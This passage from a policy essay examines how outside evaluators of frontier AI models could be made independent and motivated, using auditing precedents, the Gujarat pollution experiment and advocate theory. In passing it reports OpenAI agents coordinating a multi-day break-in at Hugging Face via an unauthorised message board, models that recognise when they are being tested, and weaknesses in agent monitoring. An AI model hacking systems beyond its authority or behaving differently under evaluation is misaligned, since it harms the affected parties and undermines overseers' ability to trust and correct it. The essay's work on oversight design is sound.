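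Skreta and Veldkamp doubt that such a rule would work well in finance. An agency can give informal advice that never becomes a rating, and a seller who gets a bad rating can alter the asset slightly so that the rating no longer applies. Both would be even easier in AI. Developers change their models constantly, often for good reasons, so a developer could truthfully say that a bad report was about an earlier version. A disclosure rule would therefore have to make developers disclose reports on earlier versions and explain what changed between versions.

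Developers might also invite fewer outsiders to test early versions if every embarrassing result became public. One compromise is to let developers delay publication of a result until they have fixed the flaw, but not prevent it altogether.

Publishing the number of attempts would help, but an exact correction also depends on how similar the attempts were, which only the developer knows. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on their similarity.

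Yang and Chen also found that most of the rankings they checked would have been unreliable even with perfect disclosure, so shopping can't be blamed for every doubtful ranking. They checked 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed sets of questions. Only three gaps were larger than chance could easily explain, even assuming that nobody had tested hidden variants. One of those three was no longer convincing if the developer had privately tried three or more variants.

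### Registering evaluations in advance

A disclosure rule is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company knows that an evaluation took place. Public registers, where researchers record a clinical trial before it starts, are meant to solve the same problem in medicine. An AI developer and its evaluator could register the model version, the subject of the tests, the result that would count as a failure and the report's due date. People could then ask about any report that did not appear.

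Arena already applies part of this idea to public models. Once it starts testing one, nobody can stop the test, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. The rule doesn't cover unreleased models, where developers have the most to gain from withholding a score.

Registering an evaluation in advance works better for fixed tests than for open-ended searches. In an open-ended search, the evaluator follows up whatever looks suspicious, so it can't list every prompt beforehand. Publishing secret questions would also make them useless. The evaluator could still register how long it will search and what access it will have, which would make it harder to end the search early or leave out an unwelcome part.

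Evidence from medicine suggests expecting only modest benefits from registration, because highly cited industry-funded trials favoured the sponsor about as often with a published protocol as without one. This is not a direct test of registration, since a published protocol doesn't reveal trials that were never published. But it suggests that a company can design a study to get the result it wants and still follow its published plan exactly. Registration also can't prevent a developer from trying a test privately before registering the official attempt.

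### Assigning the evaluator

If someone other than the developer picks the evaluator, the developer can't choose the most favourable result or the most lenient organisation. Evaluators could be assigned at random, as factory auditors were in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Having someone else choose would matter just as much in a system of competing IVOs, where developers could otherwise hire the least demanding one.

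A single assigned evaluator can still be wrong. In the example above, it would miss the flaw 30% of the time, while three assigned evaluators who all published their reports would miss it only 3% of the time. Assigning several costs more, but it makes disagreement between honest experts useful information.

Assigning evaluators also doesn't give them a reason to work hard. Skreta and Veldkamp write that having one regulated agency rate every bond would make shopping impossible, but warn that such a monopoly would have little incentive to be reliable. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) similarly argues that critics are wrong to expect accurate ratings just because issuers no longer choose and pay the agencies.

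Assigning the evaluator also does not stop a developer from choosing among its own models. A company could test 27 variants in private and send the assigned evaluator the one with the best results. If the evaluator's questions are new, the luck in those results will not carry over, and the evaluator will get a fair estimate of how that variant does on tests of this kind. But if the company chose the variant that was best at recognising tests, even an impartial evaluator with new questions could be misled.

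## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator assigned by a third party may still depend on the developer for money, information or permission to publish. People in the AI debate often call any outside evaluator independent, but engineers who check software for spacecraft and other critical systems use a stricter definition.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The engineering association IEEE (2005) divides independence into three parts in its standard 1012, on checking software. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) also covers hardware and whole systems.

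Technical independence means that the evaluators did not help build the software. They form their own view of the problem it should solve and use their own test tools. They may share a costly tool with the developer, but must first check that it does not hide errors. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to test, how and when. It sends its findings to the developer and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developer's approval. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the evaluators' budget. The developer may still provide the money, as long as it cannot reduce or stop the funding.

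Technical independence is useful even when nobody has anything to hide. NASA reports that software problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were discovered well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. Financial independence matters most when a project is late. A book from the National Academies Press warns that deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to cut independent checks when they should expand them.

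IEEE also rates the five most common arrangements:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works alongside the developer's staff | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
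| Internal | The developer's staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, who mainly check that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally require the classical form for software whose failure could kill people. The word "embedded" is confusing here because AI companies use it for outside evaluators who work on their premises. If those evaluators have their own employer and budget, they are closer to IEEE's integrated form.

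Four questions help show how independent an evaluator is: who chooses it, who pays it, who receives its report, and who can dismiss it. A developer that chooses the evaluator can pick one that shares its assumptions, which weakens technical independence. Managerial independence suffers if only the developer receives the report, or if the developer can dismiss an evaluator whose questions it dislikes. Financial independence depends on who pays the evaluator, and also on who can dismiss it, because dismissal usually ends the payments.

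### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron for about 16 years. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, a few weeks after cutting its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million. Andersen had approved the original accounts.

Andersen, Enron's auditor, was formally independent. It was a separate firm with its own methods, and it reported to a committee of Enron's outside directors as well as to Enron's managers. The rules allowed auditors to sell their clients many kinds of consulting, as long as the clients disclosed the fees. Enron disclosed that it had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000.

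If Enron had changed auditors, Andersen would have lost its audit fee as well as its consulting fees, and the audit fee was nearly as large. A ban on consulting would therefore have only roughly halved what Andersen stood to lose. Even so, the consulting fees usually get the blame, for instance in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025).

Enron provided well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, which was more than $8 billion a year. But the partners who judged Enron's accounts worked in Houston, where Enron was the biggest client, and their careers depended on Enron much more than the firm did. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Enron could also get rid of a critic without changing auditors. Soon after that discussion, it complained about Carl Bass,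 an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off the work.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. It moved the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor from executives to a committee of outside directors. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial job at the client.

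The company still chooses its auditor and pays it. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*), but Congress did not adopt the idea. The act's new audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), considered it again in 2011 and later dropped it.

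The PCAOB decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board, and listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. Under this system, which Congress created, individual companies don't control the inspectors' funding, but they still pay their own auditors.

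Inspectors still find many poor audits. The auditor had signed its opinion without enough evidence in 46% of the audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those it reviewed in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. These figures overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors pick risky ones, and an audit with too little evidence may have reached the right conclusion. But they show that an auditor can satisfy detailed rules about independence and still do too little work.

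Inspection plans have also leaked. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Its staff then went back over their work on those audits. The inspection results would therefore have been a poor measure of the firm's other work, much as a test score is a poor measure of a model that has trained on the test questions. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

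### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a much bigger change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

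The system already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

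The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a factory had to use the auditor it got.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid every auditor 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
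- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds of such a backcheck but not when one would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges were not allowed to audit these factories themselves, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. The bonus rewarded accuracy, so an auditor gained nothing by exaggerating a factory's pollution. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

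Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at factories under the old system. The auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56% were, so the auditors had falsely reported 29% of all readings as compliant. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors had apparently chosen figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

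The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance less often under the reformed one. This is the best evidence that incentives caused the change. A firm's honesty therefore depended heavily on who had hired it and whether anyone would check its work.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system, but this result is less certain. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings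 were real.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this quite well. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit. Honest reports made factories cleaner only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

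Simply checking factories more often seems to have worked less well. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a companion report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), gives preliminary results for factories that received about four government inspections a year instead of two. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

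### One package

The Gujarat experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It therefore doesn't prove that central payment alone, or random assignment alone, would work for AI evaluators.

Reported pollution in the reformed group fell through the first year, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus for accuracy began. Nothing similar happened in the other group. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after a backcheck at one of their factories, which suggests that being checked matters even without a bonus.

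Duflo and colleagues argue that backchecks, random assignment and a higher fee depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the backchecks. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. The argument is convincing, but it comes from economic reasoning, not from the experiment's results.

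The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period factories or auditors might have found ways to bribe the engineering colleges. The reform appeared to cost about $1,300 per factory and bring benefits of perhaps $7,300, but Duflo and colleagues call these estimates far from definitive.

### How far pollution resembles AI safety

A backcheck works because pollution has a true value that a second person can measure. In the reformed group, half of the backchecks took place within about ten days of the auditor's visit, with the same methods and in the same part of the factory. If the two readings were far apart, the auditor had probably done something wrong.

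Some AI evaluations can be checked by repeating them. If an evaluator reports that a model solved 62 of 100 biology problems, someone else can run the same version of the model on the same problems. This backcheck would catch invented results and many careless mistakes. The developer would have to keep the old version available, which is much easier than keeping a factory's chimney in the same state.

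An evaluator's report that it searched for flaws and found none is much harder to backcheck. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious flaw, that a proper search finds it 70% of the time, and that a second evaluator independently searches a random 20% of the models. An evaluator who does nothing and declares every model clean will be contradicted in 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 2.8% of audits. An honest evaluator, who sometimes misses flaws, will be contradicted in about 0.8%. After ten audits, probably neither would have been contradicted, so nobody could tell them apart. In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor who invented a whole set of readings ran nearly a 20% risk of exposure at each factory.

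A regulator could improve its chances of catching a lazy evaluator by occasionally supplying a model with a planted flaw. The lazy evaluator would miss the flaw every time, and an honest one would miss it about 30% of the time. But planted flaws may be unusually easy to find, so passing this check wouldn't prove that an evaluator was good at finding natural ones.

AI also has far fewer companies and evaluators than Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside evaluation of frontier models, mostly at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Their skills differ a lot, so random assignment could send a specialist in biological weapons to test a model for deception. Choosing at random from the evaluators qualified in a particular subject might work better, but some subjects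 may have only one or two.

Certificates, limits on repeat business and the threat of being struck off did not keep auditors honest while factories chose and paid them and almost nobody checked their work. This is probably the most transferable finding. It applies to AI whether or not safety can be measured, and should cause more concern if it can't.

### How AI evaluators are funded and controlled

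No large AI evaluator meets all of IEEE's conditions, but they fall short in different ways. The table compares three of these evaluators with a listed company's auditor and an auditor in the reformed Gujarat system.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who receives the report | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Developer and METR, by agreement | Donors, though developers supply free use of models | Developer, then the public in a version without some confidential evidence | Developer, by refusing access |
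| Apollo Research | Client | Client, at market rates | Client, and others as the contract allows | Client, by not renewing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developer and institute, by agreement | Taxpayers | Developer and government; the public sees some findings | Developer, by refusing access; government, by cutting the budget |
| US company auditor since 2002 | Committee of outside directors | Company | Shareholders and the public | Committee of outside directors |
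| Gujarat auditor after the reform | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Factory and regulator | Regulator |

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its former policy, which its founder described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, allowed such donations with some limits, such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total below half of METR's funding.

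The companies give METR large amounts of free model use, for research as well as for evaluations. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives. METR could probably afford to pay for much of it. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and the roughly $400,000 of AI use in its OpenAI investigation would be less than 1% of that. But METR can't buy access to unreleased models unless a developer agrees. Free access therefore threatens METR's managerial independence more than its finances.

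Using a developer's own models to search that developer's records may also weaken METR's technical independence, because the search may miss whatever those models tend to miss or conceal. Under IEEE's rule on shared tools, METR would have to test the models for this first.

Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges market rates to the organisations it works for, on the principle that evaluators should earn a fair income. It refuses pay that depends on the result, takes no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in an organisation off its evaluations. These rules are sensible, but they resemble those that bind financial auditors, and Apollo still depends on its clients for future contracts. It has an estimated 15 to 20 staff, so losing one big client could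 cost it a large share of its income.

Government institutes don't need developers' money. The UK institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. But ministers who want to attract AI companies could cut its budget or narrow its work. Political priorities can also change quickly. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute, replacing "Safety" with "Standards and Innovation", and gave it a new mission.

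### Who controls what the public reads

An evaluator can do excellent work and still mislead the public if the developer decides which results to publish. In 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by testing internal models and reading non-public evidence, then wrote a private report for each company. It worked under agreements that its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped negotiate. According to METR's own account, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its conclusions.

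This is better than letting a company approve the whole text, because METR can state a worrying conclusion even if it can't publish the evidence for it. But readers then have to trust METR. A company that approves reassuring evidence more readily than embarrassing evidence will also make itself look better. METR could reduce these problems by stating how much evidence each company withheld and whether any of it would have changed a reader's mind.

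Developers also have influence over evaluators because outside evaluation is mostly voluntary and evaluators want to be invited back. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier METR statement that it did not yet have formal commitments on access. Formal agreements help only if they cover future models, because a developer whose agreement covers a single model can choose a different evaluator for the next one.

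### The dispute over METR's personal ties

On 26 August 2026, METR published its findings on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators: two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research. Critics soon questioned how independent the investigators were.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation shortly after the investigation. Christiano also founded the research centre where METR began, and an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

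The reply deals with the most serious version of the complaint, since Christiano had no duty to OpenAI's foundation during the investigation. It doesn't establish when OpenAI first approached him, and someone who expects a position may be as reluctant to give offence as someone who already has it. But the report was unflattering to OpenAI, describing agents that coordinated a hack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two months later METR published weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Nobody has produced evidence that the marriage affected the findings.

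Critics also object to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI catastrophes. An evaluator who fears such catastrophes would probably exaggerate the danger, whereas closeness to AI companies would probably lead them to play it down. An evaluator could have both biases, but they wouldn't cancel out exactly.

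Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

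An evaluator's authority seems more important than its social ties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor. Anthropic gave METR's team access voluntarily and could withdraw it whatever the rules on friendships or marriages, although doing so would cause it some embarrassment.

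Existing standards would miss many personal conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, of which METR is a founding member, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about family and friends. The standard also lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This could plausibly happen at METR, whose donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, which itself bought shares in Anthropic in 2024. METR bans donations from AI companies' employees, but not from their investors.

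A strict ban on all such ties would exclude many qualified people. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community is small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. They have an interest in saying so, but it is probably true. The usual compromise is a cooling-off period, which Brundage and colleagues recommend in both directions. For example, someone who left Anthropic could work for METR immediately but could not assess Anthropic for perhaps a year or two. The person should also sell any shares in the company. That may take time, since former employees often can't cash out their shares until later, as Koivula and Tlaie note. When the tie is through a spouse, the simplest solution is to assign someone else to the investigation and disclose the tie.

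### Pooled funds

A pooled fund would pay evaluators with money from many developers. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading companies contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the evaluators. It would also rotate evaluators that had worked with one company for a long time, and give evaluators a protected way to report interference.

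Six companies paying $30 million each would give the fund $180 million a year, more than the UK institute's whole budget. The fund would also make evaluators less dependent on any single company. If one of the six stopped paying, an evaluator that depended entirely on the fund might lose a sixth of its income, rather than all of it, as it would if that company were its only client.

However, all six developers in a pool would still prefer cheaper tests and fewer delays, and they could put pressure on the fund together. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should provide the first money and bring the founding members together. That would make the fund quicker to set up, but it would let the companies influence its rules before any independent board existed. Voluntary payments would also allow free-riding, because a company that pays nothing still benefits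 if the fund increases public trust in AI.

A compulsory levy on developers would remove most of their control over evaluators' funding. The PCAOB's fees are a good precedent, since a listed company can't stop paying them because it dislikes an inspection. A regulator could collect the money and an independent board could spend it. Developers would still pay, but they wouldn't control the budget, so evaluators would be financially independent in IEEE's sense.

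Insurers could also pay for evaluations. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer's losses usually stop at the limit of the policy. If a developer has $100 million of cover, its insurer has little financial reason to care whether a flaw would cause $200 million of harm or $2 billion. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one way of paying evaluators, because there is so little evidence on which works best.

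Pooling also does not guarantee that evaluators get access. Gujarat combined its central pool with a legal requirement that factories submit an audit, and the regulator could punish those that did not. A fund for AI could hire excellent evaluators and still get no results if the developer denied them access. Even with access, the fund would need a way to check the evaluators' work or reward a thorough search.

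## Paying an evaluator to find flaws

An independent evaluator has no reason to please the developer, but it may have no reason to work hard either. It could run a few standard tests, find nothing and still collect its fee, and outsiders would rarely notice.

### The theory of advocates

Courts rely on both prosecutors and defence lawyers to establish the truth, though neither is expected to be neutral. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why this can work better than asking one person to investigate both sides. They assume that a contract can reward only the decision that follows from the evidence, because the quality of the evidence itself is too hard to prove.

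A regulator might keep a new model on limited release by default. It would block the model if it got only evidence of a serious flaw, and allow full release if it got only evidence that the model is unusually safe. If it got both kinds of evidence, or neither, it would keep the model on limited release. Suppose that looking for either kind costs $1 million and succeeds 30% of the time.

The regulator could hire one investigator and pay a reward whenever the regulator departs from limited release. An investigator who looks for one kind of evidence has a 30% chance of the reward. Looking for both kinds raises the chance only to 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, because the two kinds cancel out if both are found, and the investigator gets no reward. The second search costs another $1 million and adds 12 percentage points, so the reward must be at least $1 million / 0.12 = $8.3 million to make that search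 worthwhile. The regulator then pays an average of $3.5 million for $2 million of work. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would not raise the chance of a reward, and no reward would be large enough.

Now suppose the regulator hires two investigators, paying one only if it blocks the model and the other only if it allows full release. Each has a 21% chance of payment if both search, so a reward of $4.8 million apiece is enough. The regulator then pays an average of $2 million in total for the same work. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) describes the difficulty with a single investigator, who gains no more from two conflicting findings than from none.

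In frontier AI, the developer already serves as one of the two advocates, because it has plenty of reason to collect evidence that its model is safe. The theory therefore supports rewarding somebody else for evidence that it isn't. Later work also supports using advocates. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* shows that an arbitrator can do better by hearing two interested parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. According to *Partisan Advocates*, people who already favour one side are also cheaper to hire than impartial ones. METR's links with effective altruism, which its critics object to, might therefore be an advantage, since someone who already worries about AI catastrophes needs less payment to look for signs of them.

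However, the theory assumes that a neutral party decides after hearing both sides, whereas an AI developer usually makes the decision itself. Beniers and colleagues also assume that neither side can forge or conceal evidence, but a developer can easily hide an embarrassing test result. The two sides also need similar resources, and a frontier developer can afford to spend far more than any evaluator. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) found that adversarial trials achieve a given level of justice at a lower cost to society, but that each side can investigate only as much as it can afford.

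Timing matters too. If both advocates search at once over a long period, one may give up as soon as the other finds something. To keep both working, the decision-maker has to pay them even when the decision doesn't change, so they sometimes earn money for nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that it is cheaper to have them take turns, because the second advocate's contract can depend on what the first one found. For example, a developer could submit its evidence of safety, and an evaluator could then earn a reward for overturning it. But taking turns delays the release, or reduces the amount of searching if the launch date can't move.

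### Four ways to pay an evaluator

In the invented example, 5% of models have a serious flaw, and an extra $10 million of testing raises the chance of catching it from 40% to 70%. The extra search therefore succeeds with a probability of only 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. How much the evaluator gains from it depends on the contract:

| Type of pay | Evaluator's average gain from the extra search | What else the contract encourages |
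|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Nothing | Finishing early |
| Pay for accuracy | Depends on how the contract weighs different mistakes | Calling every model sound |
| Reward for each flaw found | 1.5% of the reward | Reporting doubtful flaws |
| Penalty for each flaw missed | 1.5% of the penalty, if every missed flaw comes to light | Refusing to approve any model |

Paying for accuracy worked in Gujarat because a second person could measure the same pollution. When flaws are rare, it can reward the wrong behaviour even if the truth eventually comes out. If 5% of models are flawed, an evaluator that calls every model sound without testing any would be right 95% of the time. An evaluator that searches properly, catching 70% of flawed models and wrongly flagging 10% of sound ones, would be right only 89% of the time.

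The contract could correct this by paying 19 times as much for a right verdict on a flawed model as for a right verdict on a sound one. An evaluator would then earn the same by calling every model sound as by calling every model flawed, and one that searched properly would earn 60% more. But someone still has to find out whether each model is flawed, which may take years.

### Why a reward alone is not enough for rare flaws

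If the evaluator earns money only when it finds the flaw, the extra search is worthwhile for it when 0.015 times the reward exceeds $10 million, so the reward must exceed about $667 million. Society could justify paying that much because the flaw would have caused $2 billion of harm.

The evaluator could not afford to wait for a reward, though. It would need an average of 67 searches, costing $670 million, to earn one, and it would have a 36% chance of earning none in 67 searches. METR's recent $71 million in commitments would pay for seven searches, which would have about a 10% chance of earning any reward.

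Penalties have a similar problem. A penalty of $667 million for each missed flaw would give an evaluator enough reason to search, but if only half of missed flaws were ever discovered, it would have to be $1.33 billion. Hardly any evaluator could pay even a tenth of the smaller amount, and raising a penalty above everything an evaluator owns gives it no more reason to search.

Funders should therefore pay for the search and add a reward for success. Handing over $10 million would not work, because the evaluator could keep the money and do little. Suppose the funder can verify $9.5 million of the spending from computing bills, staff hours and saved transcripts. The other $500,000 is for care that nobody can verify, such as following up an odd answer when it would be easier to move on. If the extra search has a 1.5% chance of success with that care and none without it, a reward of $500,000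 / 0.015 = $33 million is enough to make the care worthwhile. The average cost to the funder is still $10 million, but the evaluator no longer has to bear the full cost of dozens of searches that find nothing.

Even $33 million is about 190 times the largest bounty that OpenAI offers. A funder could reduce the reward needed by planting flaws in some of the models it sends for evaluation. If one model in four had a planted flaw that was as hard to find as a natural one, careful searching would find an extra flaw in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of models, and a reward of about $6.7 million would be enough. The evaluator would earn rewards fairly regularly, so it could keep good staff. However, it might specialize in the kinds of flaw that funders know how to plant.

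### Why findings need a separate judge

Suppose the evaluator in the accuracy example examines 1,000 models, of which 50 have a serious flaw. It flags 35 of those, but also 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 35 of its 130 reports, or about 27%, are right. A developer that receives a report can honestly reply that it is probably a false alarm.

As with the automated auditors of agents' logs, most of this evaluator's reports are wrong because flaws are rare, not because it is a bad evaluator. But if it earned a reward for every report, it would have a reason to report even weaker suspicions, and the share of its reports that are correct would fall below 27%.

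Somebody therefore has to check each report before anyone pays for it. If a judge confirms 90% of the real flaws and rejects 90% of the false alarms, about 32 real flaws and 10 false alarms remain, and 77% of the confirmed reports are right. The developer would benefit from rejecting reports and the evaluator from accepting them, so neither should be the judge. A judge who earns the same fee for either verdict has no such incentive, but a developer that hired the judge could still choose a sceptical one.

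Evaluators could also pay a deposit that they lose if the judge rejects a report. If a confirmed report earns $3 and a rejected one costs $1, an evaluator gains on average by reporting anything it thinks has more than a 25% chance of confirmation. The deposit should be smaller for a flaw that could kill people, because even a 10% chance of a flaw that serious is worth checking.

Checking bug reports has become harder since AI made them easy to write. In July 2026 GitHub, a site where programmers share code, split its bug bounty program into a public and a private one after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). OpenAI instead multiplies its basic bounty for high-quality reports, and says that a reliable demonstration of a bug helps its engineers fix it (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises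 top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

### How much a search is worth, and what a finding costs

People who want evaluators to find flaws despite serious drawbacks may be thinking of the expense of searching, or of the delays and cancelled releases that follow when evaluators find a flaw.

More searching is worthwhile only while it prevents more expected harm than it costs. In the example, each percentage point added to the chance of catching the flaw is worth 0.05 × 0.01 × $2 billion = $1 million to society. The extra $10 million adds 30 points at about $333,000 each, so it is worth spending. If another $10 million would raise the chance only from 70% to 78%, each point would cost $1.25 million, and the evaluator should stop. But if the flaw could cause $200 billion of harm, each point would be worth $100 million, and the evaluator should keep searching.

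Real evaluators have modest budgets by comparison. The UK institute's £66 million a year would pay for fewer than ten $10 million searches, even if it spent the money on nothing else. The fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would collect enough from each company to pay for one to five. Cheap searches sometimes succeed, but the engineers who caught Volkswagen with one were measuring something that happened on every drive.

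Acting on a finding can cost much more than the search. In one version of the example, repairing the flaw or giving up the release would cost the developer $300 million. An evaluator should ignore this cost when deciding what to report, but whoever decides on the release has to weigh it against the harm the flaw would cause. Spending $300 million makes sense to prevent $2 billion of harm, but probably not to prevent $50 million. If the evaluator makes this judgment privately, nobody else will know there was a decision to make.

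False alarms also cause delays. If each false alarm cost the developer $20 million in lost profit, an evaluator that raised them for 9.5% of models would cost it an average of $1.9 million per model, in addition to any fee. A fast judge would prevent much of this loss, so it makes sense to fund checking reports as well as searching for flaws.

### Outsiders who broke published defences

Research on image classifiers, which identify what a picture shows, provides some of the best evidence that motivated outsiders find flaws that insiders miss. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. In the 2010s many researchers published defences against this, and their own tests usually made the defences look strong.

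*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and defeated six completely and one partially. Researchers then learned to test their defences against attackers who knew how the defences worked. Even so, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all 13 of the newer defences it tested. Published defences for language models have since often failed in much the same way when other researchers attacked them hard.

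The 13 defences were not a random sample, so the total doesn't show how often published defences fail. The 2018 result is a better guide because it covered all the defences of a certain kind at one conference. There is little reason to think the people who made the defences were dishonest. They had thought of the attacks their defences could stop, but it took other people to find the attacks that would succeed.

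This supports Dewatripont and Tirole's theory quite well, since researchers gain recognition for a defence that works or for an attack that breaks one. It is weaker evidence about bonuses, because the attackers were academics and company researchers who earned no bounty for each defence they broke. Nicholas Carlini worked on both papers, so part of the explanation may be that a few people are exceptionally good at breaking defences. Higher pay can attract such people to a problem, but it can't quickly increase their number.

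### What AI companies pay for flaws

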